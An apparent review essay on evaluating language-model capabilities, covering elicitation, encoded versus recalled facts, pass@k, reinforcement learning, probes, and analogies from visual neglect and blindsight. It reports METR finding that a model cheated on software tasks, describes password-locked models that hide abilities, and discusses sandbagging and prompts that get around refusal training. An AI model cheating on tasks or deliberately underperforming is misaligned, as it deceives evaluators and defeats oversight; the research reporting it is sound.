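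Comparisons with people can also be unfair because the tests are run differently. In one experiment, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that researchers often dismiss people's grammatical errors as slips while treating a model's errors as evidence against its competence. Researchers should apply the same rule to both if the conditions are comparable.

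The difficulty with this approach is deciding which demands are extra. For example, a model told that ABC changes to ABE may correctly infer that MNO changes to MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on such puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Both sides accept that performance dropped but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability under test, and the scores can't settle that.

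Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as extra if the failure comes from parts of the model other than those that produce its successes. The rule is reasonable, but applying it requires evidence about the model's internal workings that evaluators seldom have. Without that evidence, someone determined to excuse a model could blame almost any failure on less than ideal conditions.

### What counts as trying

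One simple definition of capability that all three groups could use is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a choice of tools. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think most machine learning researchers assume something like this, but reject it themselves because it counts coincidentally correct answers as capability. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it has not added the numbers.

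Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if there is some set of conditions in which the following holds reliably across examples of the task:

*if the model tries to do the task, it succeeds.*

They use "tries" without implying will or awareness. A model tries to add if addition is the best explanation of its output. To check this, a tester changes the question in two ways. The answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". The model told to answer 57 fails the first check. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might get the sum right by luck, but would probably fail the second.

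A model can also try and fail. Suppose it answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, and gives the same answers when the tester rephrases the questions. It is responding to the right parts of the questions but getting the sums wrong. Harding and Sharadin would count these errors against the model, but they would discard answers that show no sign of an attempt, because a tester can't learn from them what would happen if the model tried.

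This works well for coincidences but less well for failures. A model that can't add might give random answers, which fail the second check, so the tester would throw out the answers that suggest it can't add. The small model that responded to passages with unrelated text also counts as not trying under this test, whether or not it could have extracted the answer. Harding and Sharadin recognize part of the difficulty. They advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that testers may then need to examine its internal states. The behavioral test can identify a failed attempt, but it can't show whether a model that makes no attempt is unable to do the task.

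This choice can greatly change a result. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Research & Development World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating, as Harding and Sharadin's method might require, gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider either figure robust.

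Discarding the runs also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks it could not do honestly, 71 hours is too high, because the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures. If it cheated because cheating was easier, 11.3 hours may be too low. A tester could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again.

A model that never tries is a problem for the definition itself. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves the ability in place but makes the model less likely to try. Prompts designed to get around the training can often get the model to use the ability again. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt ever did. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most of us would say it could no longer do the task. Philosophers have long known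 of similar cases in people, such as someone who could dance but becomes too nervous whenever they try. One remedy is to require that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, this would mean having a reasonable probability of producing the necessary text.

Harding and Sharadin's distinction also helps sort methods of elicitation. They suggest that examples in a prompt help get a model to try the intended task, while instructions to reason step by step raise its chance of success when it tries. On that account, giving examples is more like telling a patient with neglect to look left, and asking for step-by-step reasoning is more like giving a student pen and paper.

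Evaluators disagree partly because they ask different questions. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. A model behind a perfect content filter could keep the general ability to write hate speech while being unable to deliver any to users. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. AISI and a company that wants to replace a researcher could reach different conclusions about the same model and both be right. AISI needs to know what a skilled attacker could get from the model, and a single success may be enough to cause concern. The company needs to know what the model does unaided, day after day.

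### Where the views part

The groups disagree about what a cue shows, even when the question is about general ability. People who emphasize elicitation tend to take success after a better prompt as a sign that the ability was already there. Skeptics reply that the prompt may have supplied part of the solution. Harding and Sharadin's test can exclude a prompt that contains the answer, but a prompt that describes the method is harder to classify, because a model that follows the method is trying to do the task. For facts, recall experiments can help settle the question, because a tester can prompt the model to think without telling it anything about the answer.

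They also differ over information that exists inside a model but does not appear in its answer. Millière and Rathkopf hold that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, or a general method at work within a network, can be evidence of competence. An employer who needs a correct report has no use for information that never reaches the report, but evidence from inside the model may still matter if it shows that an easy change would bring the information out.

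When a model has the right evidence in its prompt and answers wrongly, there are at least three possible causes. The model may not have attended to the relevant passage, it may have processed the passage but given a memorized answer anyway (interference), or it may have had too little computation to combine the passage with the rest of the prompt. A tester who assumes the first cause will point the model to the passage. But this might help in all three cases or in only one, so the model's response to a single cue would not identify the cause.

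The last disagreement is about whether a model has anything like a visual field. Someone who only wants to know whether better elicitation will help doesn't need to settle this. It matters much more to anyone who wants to adapt the clinical tests. The trunk rotation test, for example, works only because the retina stays still while the body turns. To design a similar test for a language model, a tester would need to know what stays fixed when the prompt changes.

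## Does a cue reveal an ability or supply it?

Evaluators can more easily study whether a better prompt reveals an ability or supplies part of the answer when they test facts rather than skills. They can check whether a model reproduces a fact when the prompt resembles the text it learned the fact from, then check whether it can produce the fact without that context. Skills have no comparable text to check against, so most of the evidence about them comes from comparing models before and after training.

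### Facts a model has stored but does not recall

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had a language model write ten questions about each. They put the questions to 13 models, eight times with thinking and eight times without. Thinking means that the model produces intermediate text before it answers, either because its training taught it to or because the prompt asks it to. The grade for a question is

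*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are too vague to judge do not count.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer and has to continue it. In the other, the same text is followed by a question. A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two. Four more questions test ordinary recall without the passage. Two follow the order of the source text (direct questions) and two reverse it, and each pair has one formal and one conversational wording. A model *knows* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

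GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that the model encodes but fails to recall without it.

These tests sort facts into five profiles. The table illustrates each profile with the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and gives the share of facts in each profile for GPT-5. The shares leave out 1.6% of the facts, mostly because GPT-5's answers could not be graded.

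| Profile | What a model with this profile does | Share for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the passage about Oasis and answers all four questions without thinking | 61.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage, but needs thinking to answer all four questions | 21.5% |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage, but does not answer all four questions even with thinking | 12.2% |
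| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the passage, but answers all four questions with thinking | 0.8% |
| Encoding failure | Cannot complete the passage or answer all four questions | 4.0% |

By this definition, a model does not know the fact if it names the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis but does not name Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk. If thinking corrects its answer about the Boardwalk, the fact belongs in the second row. Otherwise, it belongs in the third. The fourth row covers a model that infers the answer, for example by recalling that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

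As models get larger, recall failures make up a larger share of their errors. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

The passages in the encoding test are strong cues, averaging 116 words. One describes Love and Money, a Glasgow band from 1985. It gives the names and instruments of the three founders who came from an earlier band, Friends Again, and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The ordinary question mentions both bands but leaves out the city, the year and the other musicians. The omitted details could help a model find a name it has stored. They could also help it guess, though it is much less likely to guess a bassist correctly than a city.

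Calderon and colleagues took several precautions against guessing. They told the model that selected the facts to reject any answer a reader could infer from the passage or from common sense. In one rejected example, the text says that an airline is based in Johannesburg and cuts off just before "South Africa." They turned thinking off in the encoding tests so that a model could not reason out the answer. They also repeated the analysis with thresholds as high as 0.99, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. The higher threshold excludes lucky guesses, but a model could still pass it by making the same good guess every time.

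Another of their instructions requires the passage to narrow the answer to one specific entity, which makes guessing easier. A passage can have only one true ending without making that ending obvious, but it may come close. One example they give of a suitable passage describes a stadium in Athens that was refurbished after centuries of disuse and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. Someone who had never read about the stadium might well guess the ending.

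The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal the answers to every model. But a stronger model also guesses better, so the small one is an imperfect comparison. Passages about events after a model's training data ended would be more informative. The model could not have stored those facts, so its score would show how often the passage alone is enough to produce the answer.

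### One success against four

The definition of knowledge is also stricter than the definition of encoding. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one out of two questions, and as known only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and the questions were independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. The definitions alone would produce a gap of 33 points, about the size of the gap in the real results.

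A model that passes one wording of a question will usually pass the other, so real questions about one fact are not independent, and the true effect of the rules is smaller. The results for GPT-5 give some idea of how much of the gap depends on the rules. GPT-5 knows about 65% of the facts it encodes by the full definition, but it passes both direct questions for 83%, so dropping the reverse questions removes about half the gap. For the other 17% of encoded facts, GPT-5 could give the answer after the passage but could not reliably give it without the passage. This is the best evidence in the study that the model has stored facts it does not recall.

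The reverse questions are harder to interpret because the encoding tests never require the reverse answer. That answer tends to be the title of the page, so passages for such a test would often contain it. Calderon and colleagues rely on the multiple-choice questions instead. Models were about as good at picking the right answer to a reverse question as to a direct one, and nine of the 13 were better at the reverse questions. They conclude that models store the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. However, a list of options that includes Oasis lets the model start from Oasis and recall the Boardwalk in the direct order. Success on the multiple-choice version therefore shows only that the model can use the fact once the name is in the prompt.

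Calderon and colleagues chose the unequal rules on purpose. They argue that one success is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, but that a model that really knows the fact should still answer correctly when the question's wording or direction changes. These definitions are sensible, but the difference between the two percentages does not measure how much knowledge a model fails to use.

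Comparisons that apply the same rules to both sides avoid this problem. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it recalls 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Rare facts are therefore much harder to recall even when the model has stored them. The thinking results also hold the rules constant, because the model answers the same four questions with and without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of encoded facts that the model had not known directly, but less than 20% of facts it had not encoded. If thinking worked mainly by deducing answers from other facts, encoding should matter less. Some of the difference may arise because encoded facts were already closer to passing, so a small improvement was enough.

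### What thinking contributes

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how thinking helps models recall facts that require no reasoning. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think," repeated to match the original length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model benefited somewhat from the extra computation. But no amount of filler matched real thinking, and on the first set very long filler reduced the benefit.

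To test whether the content mattered, they then had another model list the facts that Gemini had mentioned while thinking and remove any statement that linked the answer to the question. With thinking off, Gemini did considerably better with this list than with filler of similar length. For example, when asked who the tenth king of Nepal was, Gemini answered incorrectly without thinking and named the seventh king after filler, but it answered correctly after a list of the first nine.

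The list doesn't contain the answer, but it rules out nine candidates and puts them in an order that leads to the tenth. An evaluator who typed it into the prompt would arguably have supplied part of the answer. But Gemini produced the list itself, so everything in it was already in the model's parameters. A gain from the model's own thinking is therefore better evidence of stored knowledge than a gain from a hint. The method is less reliable when the thinking contains a false statement. On the first set of questions, the final answer was then correct 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% when every statement was true. Harder questions explain part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

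Even models trained to think don't always think in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly telling these models to think step by step improves their recall, although they don't need such an instruction for mathematics or programming. The instruction contains nothing about any particular fact, so it cannot have supplied the answers.

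### Many attempts at the same problem

An evaluator can also leave the prompt alone and let the model try again. The measure called pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore reveal abilities that a single-attempt score misses.

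Guessing also raises pass@*k* scores. Someone choosing at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right on one try and a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten. Math problems without options are harder to guess, but a model can still reach the right number by faulty reasoning. A program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so pass@*k* is more trustworthy for programming.

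Unlike a hint, repeated sampling adds nothing to the prompt. But the evaluator finds a correct attempt among the failures by using an answer key, which the model doesn't have. A high pass@*k* therefore shows that the model can produce a correct answer, but not whether it can recognize one.

In the experiments on thinking, Gekhman and colleagues gave models up to 100 attempts at each question. Thinking still helped, and in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer. This gain is hard to explain if thinking only makes an already likely answer more likely.

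### Reinforcement learning and when to reason

Training is the strongest cue an evaluator can apply, and also the one most likely to teach the model a new ability. Debate over this has centered on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of responses that led to correct answers more likely. Models usually score much better afterward, but researchers disagree about whether they have gained an ability or learned to use one they already had.

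Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with the same models after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per math problem, the trained versions did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems the base models could.

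*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests how training could do this. If the correct approach to a problem is rare, the model may settle on a wrong approach before it tries the right one. A later evaluation would find that the trained model could not solve a problem that its base model sometimes could.

The result depends on the base models' rare successes being genuine. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a grade-school math set. The base model had solved 25 of these, and it produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On a much harder competition, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case. These checks show that the base models weren't just guessing, but they cover few problems.

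*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter version of pass@*k* that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. The trained model scored well on this measure even when several automated checks all had to approve the reasoning, which is evidence that training improves more than the final answer. However, the trained model did not improve on every benchmark, and the checks were done by a model with only 8 billion parameters.

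Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make a base model perform like a thinking model without retraining it. They sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking an earlier result. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that made the model more likely to take that step. The base model then worked on problems while the thinking model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the thinking model's activations to determine which kind of step was due, then pushed the base model's activations in the matching direction.

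For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model while changing only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. When Venhoff and colleagues chose the kind of step at random in two of the pairs, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20 and 28%. Random directions made the base model perform worse than it did on its own. The improvement was therefore not a general effect of disturbing the model, and the directions were too few to plausibly contain the answers to the problems.

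The method did better than its 76% average on easy problems and worse on hard ones. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it recovered 94% of the gap on grade-school problems, but 60% and 49% on two sets of competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar drop. For larger models on harder problems, up to about half of what training added remains unexplained. Training may have created new ability, or the ability may already have been there and the directions were too crude to bring it out.

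Four other models had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, and their average recovery was only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that imitation teaches new kinds of reasoning step, whereas reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use the steps it already has. They acknowledge that their method may work less well on these models. Yue and colleagues also found that imitation can extend the range of problems a model solves.

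How to classify the base model depends on whether the capability being tested includes choosing when to use it. The base model can check its work when pushed at the right time, so it has the capability to check a calculation but leaves it unused. Solving competition problems alone also requires checking at the right time, and the thinking model supplied that timing.

### Old skills in new combinations

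A model could have every skill a problem requires and still be unable to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, and that these combinations are new skills. This is hard to test on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that the separate skills in a reasoning task are difficult even to define. Researchers therefore often use artificial tasks in which they know exactly what the model has learned.

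*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model that first learned simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Yue and colleagues made the same comparison and found the opposite. If the earlier version would need an impractical number of attempts, the ability was not available in any useful sense, though someone who believes that training only amplifies existing abilities could point to its few successes.

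Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, using each result in the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems when the model's earlier training included chains of two, but it produced no improvement when that training included only single problems, although the model could do each part. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

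*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to study questions that combine a fact from training with new information in the prompt. Models that learned by copying worked examples of the combined task were right 90% of the time on familiar facts and patterns, but only 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed much of that gap, but only in models that had already mastered both skills separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models became good at individual math skills through reinforcement learning and still failed almost every time a problem required two together. They also scored close to zero on most problems that called for a new approach.

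The experiments give conflicting results on whether a model needs some practice at combining skills before reinforcement learning can help. Either way, an evaluator can't infer from success after training that the model already had the ability. It may have had all the component skills but been unable to combine them. Success after changing only the prompt is safer evidence, as long as the prompt doesn't show how to combine the skills.

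### Abilities with a known trigger

An evaluator rarely knows for certain what an ordinary model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding a known ability in the models they tested. They trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Because they knew the ability was there, they could attribute any failure to find it to the elicitation method.

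Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself provide the capability. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

They then tried to recover the hidden abilities by further training without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good example often restored most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, and even restored abilities hidden behind a different password. When good examples were unavailable, rewarding the model's own better answers often worked, though less dependably.

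One example program can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example means the ability was already there. The same improvement after thousands of examples would be ambiguous. The experiment also includes a partial check on whether examples could have taught the skill, because the weak model had trained on the strong model's answers and remained much weaker. But it was a different and much smaller model, so its size may explain why it learned so little. A model of the strong model's size that was known to lack the skill would be a better comparison.

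These results may not carry over fully to capabilities that go unused for ordinary reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models to hide the ability in a particular way, which a few more examples may easily undo. They chose this approach because researchers knew of few natural cases.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. As with an unattended capability, the model could do the task but does not. But a cue directing it to the right information may have no effect, because the model has not overlooked anything. An evaluator who considers only missing and unattended capabilities could therefore mistake deliberate failure for a missing capability.

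### When the instruction is already there

In the Stroop test, a person sees color names printed in other colors and has to name the ink color. If the word "red" is in blue ink, the right answer is blue. Reading the word is the more practiced response, so the person has to suppress it. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes an experiment in which Suketu Patel and colleagues gave this test to language models. GPT-4o named 91% of the colors correctly in lists of 5 words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. Patel and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

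The models could identify ink colors and follow the instruction on short lists, and the instruction was still in the prompt when they failed on long ones. In another trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of 10 mismatched words with no instruction. It identified the test on its own but still got 3 of the 10 wrong, so recognizing the task did not ensure that it answered correctly.

When Patel and colleagues mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. This suggests that the models were reading the words instead of naming the colors, which is interference from a stronger habit. A long list might also cause errors for other reasons, such as small print or losing one's place, but a model that had lost its place and named colors at random would get some of them right by chance.

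Patel and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation compared with human attention. To test how far that limitation goes, an evaluator could split a list of 40 words into eight lists of 5 and repeat the instruction before each. GPT-4o's score would probably recover, since it was right 91% of the time on 5-word lists. That would confirm that the model can name the ink color of every word on the list, but not that it can keep following the instruction for 40 words in a row, because the split task would no longer require it.

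## Does information found inside a model count as usable by it?

The evidence so far about unused abilities comes mostly from behavior, such as a correct answer after a change of prompt. Researchers can also look for signs that a model processed something its answer does not reflect. Clinicians reason this way about neglect. If a word that a patient does not report still affects their next action, their visual system must have taken it in, so they are not simply blind on that side. That argument has weaknesses similar to those that arise when researchers look inside language models.

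### Words on the neglected side and the blind side

Priming is the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. For example, people decide faster that "cat" names a living thing if they have just read "dog." If the earlier word (the prime) appears on the side a patient neglects and still speeds up the response, the patient has processed its meaning. A prime shown in a blind part of the visual field should have no effect.

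Howard, in *Hemianopia or visuospatial neglect differences in information processing*, summarizes a 2017 case report by Sozzi, Marzoli and colleagues that tested both predictions in one person. The patient had left neglect from a recent right-hemisphere stroke and right hemianopia from an old lesion in the left occipital lobe. Pagani, Balconi and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminate visual neglect from hemianopia by semantic priming effect*, describe what appears to be the same patient, aged 72. A prime appeared for 200 milliseconds at one of six positions, three on each side, followed by a target word in the center. The patient pressed a key if the target named a living thing. Related primes on the neglected left side sped up the response, but those on the blind right side did not. In 69 control subjects, primes worked at all six positions, so distance from the center does not explain why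 the primes on the right had no effect in the patient.

The patient's eyes sometimes moved toward primes on the left but never toward primes on the right. Pagani and colleagues see this as a sign that automatic orienting to the neglected side was intact. But a patient who looks toward a word may also read it, in which case the priming would not show hidden processing.

Sozzi, Balconi and colleagues (2013), in *Differentiate neglect and hemianopia with semantic priming paradigm*, also tested two patients who had neglect without hemianopia. The patients responded about 60 milliseconds faster after related primes, except when the prime was at the far left, where it had no significant effect. A lack of priming at one location therefore does not prove that a patient is blind there.

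Sackur, Naccache and colleagues (2008), in *Semantic processing of neglected numbers*, did more to check that patients had not seen the primes. Four women with neglect decided whether a number in the center of a screen was larger or smaller than 5. Before it, another number, the prime, appeared on the left or right for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for them to move their eyes to it. They responded faster when both numbers were smaller than 5, such as 1 followed by 4, or both were larger, even when the prime was on the left, the side they neglected. The numbers appeared both as digits and as words, which helped separate the effect of meaning from that of shape. Afterward, the patients said whether they had seen anything on the left and tried to judge whether a number had been there. Sackur and colleagues conclude from these checks that the patients had not consciously seen the left-hand primes.

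### The burning house

In 1988, Marshall and Halligan showed a patient, P.S., two drawings of a house, identical except that the left side of one was on fire. P.S. had left neglect and said the drawings were the same. But when asked which house she would prefer to live in, she reliably chose the one that was not burning. The usual interpretation is that she had understood the fire without being aware of it.

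P.S. also had left hemianopia, a loss of vision in the left half of the visual field. She could move her head and eyes freely, so she could have brought the flames into the working half, and her hemianopia did not explain why she missed them. Her choices are therefore evidence that she processed something on the left of the drawing, but not that the left half of her visual field worked.

Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025), in *Burning houses revisited*, repeated the test with 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. They added pairs in which one house had shading on one side instead of fire. Under the criteria they had set in advance, only one patient, who did not have neglect, reliably preferred the intact house while reporting that the two were identical. Under looser criteria, 1 of the 21 patients with neglect and 5 of the 33 without it showed this pattern.

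All six avoided the shaded houses about as much as the burning ones. They may have registered that one drawing had something extra on it without recognizing fire. A test of hidden processing therefore needs a comparison that removes the meaning but keeps the visual difference. Without one, a researcher can detect that some information got through but be wrong about what it was.

### Processing in a field that tests as blind

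The priming argument also assumes that people with hemianopia process nothing shown in the blind part of their visual field. Yet some people respond to objects in a part of the visual field that tests as blind, which is called blindsight. *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998) describes two people with right hemianopia who were asked to give the meaning of ambiguous words such as "bank." A word such as "money" or "river" appeared briefly in the blind field before each ambiguous word, and it consistently biased the meaning they gave. When they were asked to choose which of two visible words was closer in meaning to the one in the blind field, they did not reliably do better than chance. Priming can therefore occur in hemianopia, and an indirect test can detect it when a direct question does not.

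Blindsight occurs in more than a few unusual patients. In *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025) studied 39 people who had lost part of their visual field through damage to the primary visual cortex and had no other neurological deficit. Participants had to say in which of two intervals a moving striped pattern had appeared in their blind area. Willis and colleagues classified 20 of the 39 as having blindsight. All 39 had joined studies of hemianopia and residual vision, so the share among patients in general may differ.

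*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers disagree about whether blindsight is unconscious vision or poor conscious vision that patients hesitate to report. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* notes that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose from several levels of awareness instead of only "seen" and "not seen." All eight patients in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* at least occasionally reported seeing or sensing something in the blind field, although some of these reports followed eye movements toward the object. On either account, some information from the blind field reaches the brain.

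Hidden processing can still help with diagnosis, as in the Brentano illusion test. But priming on the affected side does not rule out hemianopia, and its absence does not rule out neglect.

Derrien and colleagues discuss a patient, known as GY, who could indicate the direction of an arrow in his blind field without being aware of it. When researchers asked him to give the opposite direction, he did no better than chance. The arrow's direction was available to guide a simple response, but GY could not apply a rule to it. Researchers who find information inside a language model likewise have to ask what the model can use it for.

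### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used probes to investigate why models miss information in long prompts. In one task, the prompt contained 30 documents and a question whose answer appeared in only one of them. In the other, it contained 100 pairs of random codes, and the model had to give the partner of a particular code.

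To train a probe for the first task, the researchers run the model on many prompts and save its activations at the last token, just before it starts to answer. They label each set of activations with the position of the right document, from 1 to 30. For one layer, let *x* be the list of activations. The probe gives each position *j* a score,

*s*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ · *x* + *b*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*, and *b*ⱼ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the 30 scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and constants to raise the probability of the correct position. The language model itself does not change. The researchers repeat this for every layer, then test the probes on prompts with documents that did not appear in training. A probe that guessed would be right about once in 30 attempts.

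Lu and colleagues trained each probe ten times to average out the effects of random starting values. For both tasks, and wherever the right item was in the prompt, the best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's answers, and it was almost perfect on the pairs of codes. They call this gap "know but don't tell." They tested small models from 2024, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so the results don't show how often current models fail.

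The probe had an easier task than the model. It only had to pick a position, while the model had to find the answer within the document and state it, or reproduce a random 32-character code. A model could locate the right pair and still copy it incorrectly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where information is differs from being able to cite it. It would be fairer to ask the model for the position and compare its answer with the probe's.

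They also found that when the probe reached its best accuracy in a later layer, the model's answers tended to be worse. The model may have located some documents too late for the remaining layers to use them. But some positions may be harder, which would both delay the probe's peak and reduce the model's accuracy.

### What a probe can read and the model cannot use

A probe might succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model can use. It might learn to do the task itself from the training labels, using activations that contain the information needed for the task but not the result. It might also detect information that is in the activations but has no effect on the model's answer. Each layer responds to only some patterns in the activations, and a probe's training doesn't restrict it to patterns that affect later layers.

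In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which check how much a probe can learn on its own. Suppose a probe can read from a model's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels have no meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar.

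The results of Lu and colleagues are unlikely to come from the probe learning the task itself. Their test prompts contained new documents and new codes, so memorization would not have helped much. The probe also received only the activations at the last token, not the documents, and it could only compute weighted sums. The model must therefore have done most of the matching between the question and the right item. The activations probably contained the position, but that doesn't make it likely that later layers could use it.

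To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the patterns that let a simple probe read a property, such as a word's part of speech, and then lets the model continue from the altered activations. They compared the effect with that of removing random patterns, since any damage might make a model worse. How well a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much the model's predictions depended on it.

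Removal is less useful for studying failures. If a model already gives the wrong answer, removing information it was not using will probably leave the answer wrong, and removing information it was using badly might do the same. Removal can show that a model depends on certain information when it succeeds. To find out whether a failing model could use the information, an evaluator has to make that information stronger or easier to use.

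### Image information without a trained probe

Some tests avoid the problem of what a probe learns by not training one. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) studied models that accept both images and text. These models divide an image into patches and process them much as they process text tokens. In each attention step, a patch has a *key*, which helps determine how much weight it receives, and a *value*, which is what it contributes. The image's values do not depend on the question, because the image normally comes first and each token can draw only on earlier ones.

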